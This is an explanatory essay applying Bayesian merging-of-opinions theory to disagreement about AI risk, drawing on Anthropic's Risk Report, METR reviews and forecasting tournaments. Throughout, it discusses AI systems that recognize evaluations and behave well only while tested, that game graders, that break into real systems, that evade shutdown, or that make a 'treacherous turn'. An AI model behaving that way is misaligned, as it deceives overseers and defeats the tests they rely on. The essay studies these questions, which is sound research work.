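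A model's beliefs about its surroundings can create the same ambiguity. Suppose developers tell a model that a cybersecurity test is a simulation, but a configuration error has connected the model to the internet, and it breaks into a real outside system.

One reading is that people were mainly at fault, and that the model did roughly what it was instructed to do in a setting it had reason to think was artificial. The other is that the model's restraint depended on what it believed about the setting, and that it settled on the belief that let it continue. Counting such incidents would not show which reading is right, because both explain why they happen.

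### A clean safety test

Good results have the same problem. A system may pass a safety test because it is well disposed, or because it recognizes the test and behaves well only while the test lasts.

Suppose two evaluators each give a 20% probability that a system is badly disposed. Both assume that a well-disposed system passes every test, and that a badly disposed one fails 30% of tests unless it can recognize them, in which case it always passes. They disagree only about how likely a badly disposed system is to have this ability. The worried evaluator says 90%, and the relaxed one says 10%. A long series of clean tests nearly rules out a badly disposed system that can't recognize tests, but doesn't count against one that can relative to a well-disposed system. Both evaluators become nearly certain that the next test will be clean, but the relaxed evaluator's probability that the system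 is badly disposed falls toward 2.4%, while the worried evaluator's never falls below 18%.

A very long clean record could even be a warning sign. If a well-disposed system makes honest mistakes in 5% of tests, ten clean tests reduce the relaxed evaluator's probability of bad dispositions from 20% to about 5%. A hundred clean tests raise it to about 81%, because a well-disposed system would almost certainly have made a mistake by then.

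Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that risk is low because the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit several kinds of harm. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

METR's October review reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its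 methods would detect a higher risk.

So the two organizations agree about the present level of risk but weigh the reasons for it differently. As with the two people who agreed about the coin "matching", an event could make them disagree. If a much more capable model passed the same tests, Anthropic's arguments about alignment and safeguards might still apply, but METR's main reason would no longer hold.

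Premise 3 is also weak here, because outsiders see less of the evidence than the company does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns a related question, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it. Publishing everything would therefore help with premise 3 but might not settle the question.

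The two organizations also drew different conclusions about a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Two accounts of the same year

The same year of evidence fits very different accounts of AI. One argument that the risk of an AI takeover is high starts with how models are trained. Training may reward them for high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to game the grading. On this view, the July break-in is close to a direct observation of that process. If the same pressure applies to more capable systems, responding to one incident leaves its cause in place.

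In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society, but argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace more than progress in capabilities will. They see existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and alignment as only one of many defences. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from failures, the most neglected defence. On this account, a model that games its tests is a serious problem, but a catastrophe would also require many other safeguards to fail.

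Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the picture of it as a separate, highly autonomous species. Someone who accepts that picture will read incidents as information about the AI's own goals, while someone who rejects it will read them as information about how companies build and supervise a product.

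The two sides agree about much that can be observed. In November 2025, supporters of the "normal technology" view and people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman, published a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025). They expected AI systems to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029, even as their economic impact came to rival the internet's. They also agreed that safety can't depend on training alone and that developers need independent audits. This agreement is useful for policy, but it is what we would expect if their near-term forecasts had converged while their views on the hidden question still differed.

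### Stating predictions in advance

A natural reply is that likelihoods are also claims that evidence can test. In the example of repaired failures, both readings predict the same rate of failures, but their other predictions can differ. Suppose both people accept that 70% of repaired flaws will reappear in the next generation of models if failures are early signs of a catastrophe, but only 20% will if repair is making the technology safe.

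Each flaw that reappears then multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 3.5, and each one that doesn't multiplies them by 0.375. If seven out of ten reappear, the sceptic's probability rises from 0.03% to about 9%. If two out of ten do, the concerned forecaster's probability falls from 50% to about 0.5%. The two forecasters now share likelihood ratios for how to read a repaired failure, so evidence can again bring them together.

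People have to state their predictions before the results arrive, because almost any outcome can be made to fit a theory afterwards. Writing predictions down also exposes one-sided reasoning. The sceptic in the example lowers the probability of catastrophe after a year with a repaired failure, so they have to raise it after a year without one, from 0.12% to 0.16%. A sceptic who lowers the probability after both kinds of year has made a mistake, and so has a concerned forecaster who raises it after both.

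The climate study *Rational Irrationality* reports that fitting models like those of Jern and colleagues to experimental data can help identify the factors behind polarization. Researchers could run a similar study on AI, asking people how likely an incident would be under each hypothesis to find out whether they disagree about the incident or about a background assumption, such as how well institutions repair failures.

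The method works best where somebody already knows the hidden fact. Researchers can train a system to have a particular flaw and then check whether an independent team's tests find it. If the tests miss 10% of planted flaws, both evaluators in the earlier example have a reason to move their estimates of the chance that a badly disposed system would pass closer to 10%. The remaining dispute is whether accidental flaws are as easy to detect as planted ones, which is a narrower question but harder to test.

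It works worst for the row of the table for worlds where a catastrophe is coming. Those numbers are the rates at which repaired failures occur in worlds that later end in disaster, and nobody has a sample of such worlds. Forecasters can test parts of the scenario, such as whether flaws return or whether models behave differently when given no sign that they are being monitored. But the step from those parts to the catastrophe is a matter of judgement, and two people who agree about every tested part can still give that step very different probabilities.

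## Learning about a process that keeps changing

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't require a stable process, so it can apply to AI systems even though they change from year to year. If a casino swaps its coin for a new one every night, Ada and Ben can still both be certain that their forecasts will merge, as long as they agree on which events are possible over all the nights to come.

Change in the process hinders the merging of opinions indirectly. It makes it harder for people to agree on which events are possible, makes old observations less informative, and misleads anyone who assumes the process is fixed.

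### Starting again with each generation

Suppose Ada and Ben forecast whether each new generation of AI models will have a serious failure in its first year. Ada gives every generation a 5% chance of failure, and Ben gives each one 1%. Both treat the generations as independent, so the record of earlier generations never affects their forecasts.

Shizuo Kakutani's 1948 theorem, which QuantEcon presents, settles whether such opinions merge. It covers two people who each treat the observations as independent and who agree on which outcomes of each observation are possible. Each person's probabilities can change from one observation to the next. We use Vovk's betting formula to calculate the overlap for each observation, then multiply the overlaps. If the product stays above some positive number, the two opinions are mutually absolutely continuous, so they merge. The only other possibility is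 that the product shrinks to zero and the opinions are mutually singular.

For Ada and Ben, the overlap for each generation is √(0.05 × 0.01) + √(0.95 × 0.99), or about 0.992. The product of these overlaps is 0.45 after 100 generations and 0.0004 after 1,000, and it tends to zero. Their forecasts for the next generation differ by only four percentage points, but the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is 1 and remains 1.

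Like the proof of the merging theorem, this proof uses the ratio of Ben's probability for the record so far to Ada's. Ada's expected value for the square root of this ratio equals the product of the overlaps so far. If the product goes to zero, Ada is certain that the ratio will too, which means the record will count overwhelmingly against Ben. By the same argument, Ben is certain that it will count overwhelmingly against Ada.

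In QuantEcon's exercise, two people disagree about where each reading will be centred. If their centres for a reading differ by g, the overlap between their forecasts is e^(−g²/8), so whether the gaps shrink fast enough for their opinions to merge depends on the sum of the squared gaps.

| Gap at the m-th observation | Product of overlaps after 100 | After 10,000 | Do they merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
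| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²² | practically 0 | No |
| 2/√m | 0.075 | 0.0075 | No |
| 2/m | 0.442 | 0.439 | Yes |

If the gaps are 2/√m, the squared gaps are 4, 2, 1.33, 1 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If the gaps are 2/m, the squared gaps are 4, 1, 0.44, 0.25 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 6.6. In this second case, the distance over the whole future falls from 0.80 at the start to 0.08 after 100 observations.

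Both people could have worked out this schedule in advance, because they always disagreed less about later observations than about earlier ones. People who disagree about AI, however, usually differ most about the systems furthest in the future. If they also treat each generation of systems as a fresh start, their opinions have no prospect of merging.

Ada's and Ben's opinions can merge if they treat the generations as draws from a common unknown rate, so that each generation is evidence about the next. Suppose Ada's prior for this rate is Beta(5, 95) and Ben's is Beta(1, 99). Their initial forecasts are still 5% and 1%, but the gap between them after n generations is now 4/(100 + n). The theorem applies, but the gap shrinks slowly. It is still 3.6 percentage points after ten generations and takes 100 generations to halve. If both held their opinions a tenth as firmly, with priors of Beta(0.5,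 9.5) and Beta(0.1, 9.9), the gap would halve after ten generations.

More thorough testing of each generation can't replace this assumption. If Ada and Ben think the generations are unrelated, they can learn everything about the current one, agree on it completely, and still go back to 5% and 1% when the next one arrives.

### Two regimes with occasional switches

More realistically, findings stay valid for a while and then the process changes. The simplest model of this has two regimes. Suppose AI systems fail 5% of monthly safety tests in a calm regime and 20% in a troubled one, and each month the regime has a fixed chance s of switching.

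Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derive the best way to update in such a model when s is known. If p is a person's probability that the regime was troubled last month, then before this month's test it becomes

p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × s

The person then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of the new result, as usual. If s is 10%, someone who was 99% sure last month begins this month at 89.2%. Nobody can begin the month more than 90% sure, however strong the old evidence was.

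This extra step makes people's starting opinions matter less over time. In the coin example, Ada's odds stayed at nine times Ben's forever. Here, if two people agree on s and on the likelihood ratios, the logarithm of the ratio between their odds shrinks each month to at most 1 − 2s times its previous size, whatever the tests show. Suppose their odds that the present regime is troubled start a factor of 208 apart, like the two groups' odds of catastrophe. If s is 10%, the factor is at most 1.8 after ten months and 1.06 after 20. If s is 1%, reaching 1.06 could take about 18 years.

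If both people could observe the regime directly, their forecasts would agree at once. QuantEcon notes that people who agree on how the state changes, and can see its present value, have nothing left to disagree about. But usually nobody knows s, and disagreements about s are much harder to remove.

*Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments* (Radillo, Veliz-Cuba and colleagues, 2016) shows how an ideal observer learns s. The observer uses the same counting rule as for estimating a coin's bias, but counts switches instead of heads. When the readings are noisy, the observer can't be sure how many switches have occurred, so it has to average over every possible count.

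To see how this affects a disagreement, suppose the regime can now switch once a year. Ada begins as if she had seen two switches in 20 years, and Ben as if he had seen 0.2. The table assumes both can tell when a switch happens.

| Years watched | Switches seen | Ada's estimate of s | Ben's estimate of s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 0.5% | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 7.5% | 3% | 2.5 |
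| 20 | 3 | 12.5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 8.5% | 1.2 |

Quiet years lower both estimates but leave Ada's at ten times Ben's, and only switches reduce that ratio. After 20 quiet years, Ada and Ben agree that the present regime is calm, and their estimates for the coming year differ by only 4.5 percentage points. But Ada gives a 37% chance of at least one switch in the next ten years, while Ben gives 4%.

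Judging the current regime well is only weak evidence of having the better estimate of s. In one of Radillo and colleagues' simulations, the true rate was 5%, and an observer who wrongly assumed 3% identified the current regime almost as well as one who knew the true rate. *Hierarchical inference interactions in dynamic environments* (Kilpatrick, Eissa and colleagues, 2019) finds that how fast an observer learns about both the regime and the switching rate depends mostly on how the observer combines information from before and after switches. When there have been hardly any switches, the observer has little such information to combine.

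*The market price of risk and the equity premium* (Cogley and Sargent, 2008) builds on Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's hypothesis that the Great Depression heightened people's fears of economic instability. The consumer in the paper's model starts with a pessimistic prior and learns from later data. An economist who assumed that this consumer already knew the true probabilities would mistake the pessimism for a strong dislike of risk.

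### Averaging over a change

A learner who doesn't expect the regime to switch can become very confident in a failure rate that matches neither regime. Suppose systems fail 20 of 400 tests (5%) in the calm regime, the regime switches, and they fail 20 of the next 100 (20%). A learner who treats all 500 tests as repeated trials, and who began by considering every failure rate equally likely, now estimates the rate at 8.2%, with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points.

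The failure rate was never 8.2%, and the present rate of 20% is almost ten standard errors above that estimate. The estimate would reach 19% only after about 5,600 tests in the new regime. Two people who made this mistake would agree closely throughout, because they would be averaging the same tests.

Leike describes a standard called almost weak merging, under which two forecasts may still differ substantially, as long as they do so in a shrinking share of periods. In one example, a forecaster is certain that every observation will be 1. A second forecaster agrees except in certain periods, when it gives 1 only a 50% chance. These periods never stop occurring, but they make up a smaller and smaller part of the record. Forecasts that fail only when the regime switches can likewise have an excellent average record, even though they miss important changes.

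### Discounting old data

The usual remedy is to give old data less weight. If the learner counts each test 2% less than the one after it, the estimate after the same 500 tests is about 18%, close to the present rate.

Discounting old tests prevents the learner from getting the full benefit of a long record. If the failure rate stayed at 5%, the discounted estimate would always have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, as if the learner had seen only 99 tests. Someone who counted 10,000 tests equally would have a standard error of 0.2 points. Discounting also nearly erases old failures. A failure from 200 tests ago has less than 2% of the weight of a new one, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to estimate the risk of rare disasters.

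Glaze and colleagues show that a fixed discount only approximates the best rule. The best rule resembles steady forgetting when the evidence is weak, and resembles adding up all the evidence until confidence reaches a ceiling when the evidence is strong. Someone who expects frequent switches will notice a real one sooner but will be worse at recognizing a steady signal. This trade-off is most severe when each observation is weak, as many observations about AI risk are.

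Discounting older observations can be consistent with conditionalization. *Stock Market Volatility and Learning* (2016) describes a prior about share prices under which investors should always give the newest observation the same weight, however many came before it. Prices in this model go through cycles because investors' expectations follow recent price growth.

Discounting older tests also doesn't settle Ada and Ben's argument. From the same 500 tests, Ada estimates 18% if she counts each test 2% less than the next, while Ben estimates about 9% if he counts each only 0.2% less. Their discount rates are in effect opinions about how often the regime switches, so they choose different rates because they disagree about s.

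Practice can teach people roughly how fast to discount old evidence. Glaze and colleagues asked 48 people to judge which of two triangles was the source of a star. The chance that the source would switch after each trial ranged from 5% to 95% across blocks of trials, and nobody told the participants what that chance was. The switching rates implied by their choices correlated with the real ones at 0.72. Piet, El Hady and Brody (2018), in *Rats adopt the optimal timescale for evidence integration in a dynamic environment*, report that people in earlier studies discounted old evidence, but not at the best rate. Their rats did use the best rate, once the researchers allowed for noise in the animals' senses. But even in Glaze and colleagues' slowest blocks, the source switched about once in 20 trials, which gave participants more practice than anyone forecasting AI gets.

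### Do findings about today's systems carry over?

In the dispute over AI risk, the most important change would come when AI systems reach some level of capability. If findings about weaker systems don't apply above that level, decades of good results might not be informative about the systems that could cause a catastrophe.

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano argued for continuity on the grounds that there will probably be a slightly less capable AI before there is an incredibly capable one. If so, developers can check at each small step whether what they learned from the last generation still holds, and dangerous problems may first appear in milder forms. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI as a normal technology also favours continuity. Not everyone who accepts continuity is a sceptic, since Christiano considers an AI takeover a serious risk.

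In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that many of the problems of controlling a superintelligent system won't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. Nate Soares made a related argument the same year about what he called a "sharp left turn". He expected that at some point a system's abilities would carry over to new domains but the properties that had kept it safe would not.

An AI system's behaviour could change suddenly even if its abilities improve smoothly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which a system with bad goals behaves well while it is weak, because misbehaving would get it shut down or retrained, and then misbehaves once it is strong enough to win. Supporters of continuity can answer that the first systems to try this would probably do it badly and get caught. That depends on systems trying to deceive people before they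 are good at it, and on people recognizing the attempts.

Tests on today's systems can't settle this dispute, as a small calculation shows. Let b be the probability that findings stop applying somewhere between today's systems and far more capable ones. Suppose everyone agrees that, if they do stop, a far more capable system has a 50% chance of being safe. Then even if people became certain that today's systems are safe, their probability that the later system is safe would be 1 − b/2, which is 97.5% for someone whose b is 5% and 70% for someone whose b is 60%. As in the two-regime model, the possibility of a switch limits how confident today's evidence can make anyone about later systems.

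### How quickly findings expired in 2026

We can learn about b only by checking whether findings about one generation hold for the next. Findings about capability have recently held up poorly. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. People could solve every environment, while the leading models scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

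Findings about usefulness also went out of date quickly. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), early-2025 models had slowed experienced open-source developers down, but newer models seem to speed software developers up considerably. The size of the effect is hard to establish. In July, METR (2026) cited self-reported estimates that AI was making researchers about two or four times as productive, but noted that both sources urged great caution.

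The pace of AI progress has itself changed. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is roughly the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR first estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months. METR also suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points to support this. Its later estimate, based on models from 2024 onwards, was a doubling every three and a half months or so. Over two years, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about 11 and the second by about 116, so forecasts based on the old trend would soon be far too low.

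Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for such a change more formally. The researchers fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data that hadn't been used to fit it. They found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, and they attribute the acceleration to reasoning models.

The post on time horizons predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimates suggest faster progress instead, at least for 2026. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It also calculated from OpenAI's data that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

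If we count 2024 and 2026 as two switches in the pace of progress over seven years, Ada's estimate of s becomes about 15% a year and Ben's about 8%. Their estimates first differed by a factor of ten and now differ by less than a factor of two. So the record may already be long enough to bring people closer together on how often the pace of AI progress changes.

This record's implications for b are less clear. A supporter of continuity can point out that faster progress still follows a curve, and that findings about what a model can do are not findings about how it is disposed to behave. The closest evidence about behaviour concerns the tests themselves. In November, Girit, Hariharan and Shor reported in METR's *Notes* on an examination of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, which found that recent models can increasingly distinguish the two kinds, often from signs that an environment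 is fake or a task is a trap. There is therefore a break in what the tests measure, whether or not the models' dispositions have changed, and a clean result may be weaker evidence about a strong model than it was about a weak one.

Researchers could estimate b more directly by using each generation's safety findings to predict the next generation's behaviour and counting how often the predictions fail. Suppose the findings carried over ten times in a row. Someone who treated the steps as draws with a common unknown rate of breaks, and who initially considered every rate equally likely, would then give the next step a 1 in 12 chance of a break. Someone who thinks the step to systems capable of taking over is unlike all the earlier ones would have no reason to change their estimate for that step.

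## What forecasters did when they shared evidence and arguments about AI risk

The theorems describe people who follow Bayes' rule exactly, which real people don't. Since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagree about AI risk and recorded how their probabilities changed as they exchanged evidence and arguments. It has also followed a larger panel of forecasters through a period of very fast AI progress.

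### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. The rest were superforecasters, generalists selected for a strong record on short-range questions. The organizers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organizers, explains that they asked separately about extinction and about catastrophe, meaning the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. These are the median forecasts for extinction caused by AI:

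| AI causes extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio of their odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, neither side persuaded the other much, although the two sides often agreed about short-term developments in AI. The ratio of their odds of extinction is smaller for later dates, which suggests that they disagree partly about when extinction might happen.

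The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that forecasters' views didn't move because many of them might never have seen the arguments about AI extinction before, and a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, might not have been enough for them to absorb the arguments.

### Eight weeks on one question

The 2023 study tested that explanation. The Institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and other people in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned participants. For eight weeks in April and May, the two groups read background material and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups learned to summarize the other's arguments well, so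 misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the results.

The sceptical group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's odds fell from about 333 times the sceptical group's to about 208 times.

Some of that movement had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics could see the same news. If everyone had updated on the same evidence with the same likelihood ratio, both medians would have moved in the same direction. But the shifts were small, and one or two people can move the median of a group of 11 that much.

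The sceptics look much more stubborn than the concerned group if we measure the change in percentage points. By that measure, the concerned group moved a fifth of the way towards the sceptics, while the sceptics moved less than a thousandth of the way towards the concerned group. In log odds, the concerned group moved 5% of the way and the sceptics 3%. Log odds give a fairer comparison because evidence multiplies odds.

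The two groups' forecasts reflected different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began with the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were an unreliable guide to the future.

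Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about that last difference. One suggested that sceptics can point out that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened, while concerned people need a longer argument to explain why the future will be different. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. That reader thought that if these arguments couldn't raise skilled forecasters' estimates even to 1% or 2%, this was a strong sign that they weren't good enough. The reply assumes that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to questions about 2100, which nobody has been able to check.

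### How to score a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions that would resolve soon, usually by 2030, and whose answers would change someone's estimate of the distant risk. A question about a dramatic event is a poor crux if the event almost certainly won't happen, so a question's score has to combine how much each answer would change a person's estimate with how likely that answer is.

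Rosenberg and colleagues called this score the value of information. They illustrate it with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and gives the crux a 20% chance. The participant's estimate falls to 6.2% if the crux happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. These numbers are coherent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

We can measure the participant's uncertainty in bits, where a probability of 50% is one bit and certainty is zero. A probability of 25% leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The crux question's two possible answers would leave 0.34 and 0.88 bits, or 0.77 on average when weighted by how likely each answer is, so the expected reduction is about 0.04 bits. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.81 bits, so the crux is about 5% as informative as knowing the outcome.

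In the matching example for a sceptic, the estimate starts at 1% and either rises to 3.37% or falls to 0.41%, which the same calculation scores at about 9% of the maximum. For at least half the participants in each group, the best question scored at least 5–10% of the maximum. A typical participant therefore had at least one question whose answer would be informative, though far less so than the oracle's.

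But the groups wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The near-term economic effects of AI, which people often argue about, weren't strong cruxes for either group.

### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

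A second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much the answer to a question is expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. The highest-scoring question was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the researchers calculated that the answer would reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48 on average, or by about 5%.

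Such numbers tend to be small for a mathematical reason. Suppose Fay and Gus agree on how likely a crux is. Then the gap between their estimates today is the average of the gaps they would have after each answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. If one answer would bring them closer, the other has to move them further apart, and the gap can't shrink on average.

So we can expect a question to bring two people closer to agreement only if they expect different answers to it. Suppose Fay thinks it 90% likely that some AI system will evade shutdown by 2030, and Gus thinks it 10% likely. Both would put the risk of catastrophe at 22% if this happens and at 2% if it doesn't. Today Fay's estimate is 20% and Gus's is 4%, and either answer would bring them into complete agreement. But in that case, they disagree about catastrophe now only because they disagree about what will happen by 2030.

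Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that different expectations about 2030 don't explain most of the disagreement between the two groups, at least on the questions they examined. The Institute remarked that people who disagree a lot probably can't find a single question that would do much to resolve their disagreement, because if there were one, they would already disagree less.

Learning the answers to several cruxes might move the groups further than learning the answer to one. The researchers couldn't say how far the groups would move after learning all of them, because they didn't know how the answers would be related. For example, a finding that AI systems seek power is more likely in a world where AI can also write and deploy other AI systems, so these two findings together would count for less than two independent pieces of evidence.

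### More agreement about the next thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms from AI. These harms included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average self-reported well-being below 4 out of 10. The median probability that at least one of them would happen within 1,000 years was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics, so the groups' odds differed by a factor of about 1.6.

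This question changed both the period and the outcomes, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from each change. The original definition of existential catastrophe was narrow enough to exclude an AI takeover that left several million people alive with a working economy, so some participants may have thought a takeover much more likely than an existential catastrophe.

Part of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups expected that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But when asked what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. Many sceptics expected a long period in which machines do most thinking tasks better than people but people still run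 the world. They also expected that killing everyone would remain hard and that society would respond better to the dangers.

Waiting can settle disagreement about dates. If people are still firmly in control in 2070, the concerned group will have been wrong about the timing, and the sceptics will have been wrong about it if people lose control in the 2040s. The wash-out argument's difficulty is with premise 5, because either result would come too late to guide the decisions people have to make before then.

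### Looking for better questions

Perhaps the participants hadn't found the best cruxes. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a more systematic search. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for events that would greatly change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases conditional on an earlier event. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for resolving them. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how each answer would change their view.

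The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The scores below are the superforecasters' averages, as a percentage of the value of an oracle's answer.

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffectual response? | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or freedom of movement? | 3.55% |
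| How much revenue will deep learning bring in? | 1.68% |
| Will developers have to disable an AI that seeks power? | 1.59% |
| Will pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible? | 1.37% |
| Best platform question: will an effort to align very advanced AI succeed? | 0.28% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, so people who want to know whether they are converging on AI risk may be tracking the wrong events. But these results come from only eight people, who made difficult judgements quickly. Even the best question was only about 6% as informative as the oracle's answer, and it can resolve positively only after AI has killed a large number of people.

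The interviewed experts tended to value questions about alignment more than the superforecasters did, as in the 2023 study. Both groups cared about concrete harms. McCaslin and colleagues warn that all their experts were very worried about AI and all their superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so they can't tell whether training, forecasting skill or level of worry explains the difference.

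### Who was right about the near future

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
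|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four questions aren't independent, because they all depended on how fast language models improved. If they were independent, the results would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. If we treat them as a single question and use the average ratio, the results favour the experts by a little under 3 to 1.

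The experts did worse on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, for example, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends.

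So the record doesn't show that one group forecasts better, and it is little help in judging the long-term risk. The Institute found correlations close to zero between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. An observer who trusted the most accurate forecasters would have found them on both sides of the AI question. The test was limited, since most of the questions weren't about AI and the participants differed little in accuracy.

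The questions that resolve in 2030 may not separate the groups much either. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

Superforecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that they and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated progress, and only slightly.

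### Nine months of shared evidence

The 2022 and 2023 studies lasted only a few months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. The panel can therefore show how people respond to evidence over a longer period.

In mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale the statistician Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Institute asked again in April and May 2026, and its paper *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times.

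| Group | Mean forecast, 2025 | Mean forecast, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17 points. Both groups moved in the same direction, and the group that had been more wrong about AI progress moved further. This is roughly what the wash-out argument predicts. But over the same nine months, the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

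The averages also don't show that some forecasters changed their minds substantially, in both directions. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

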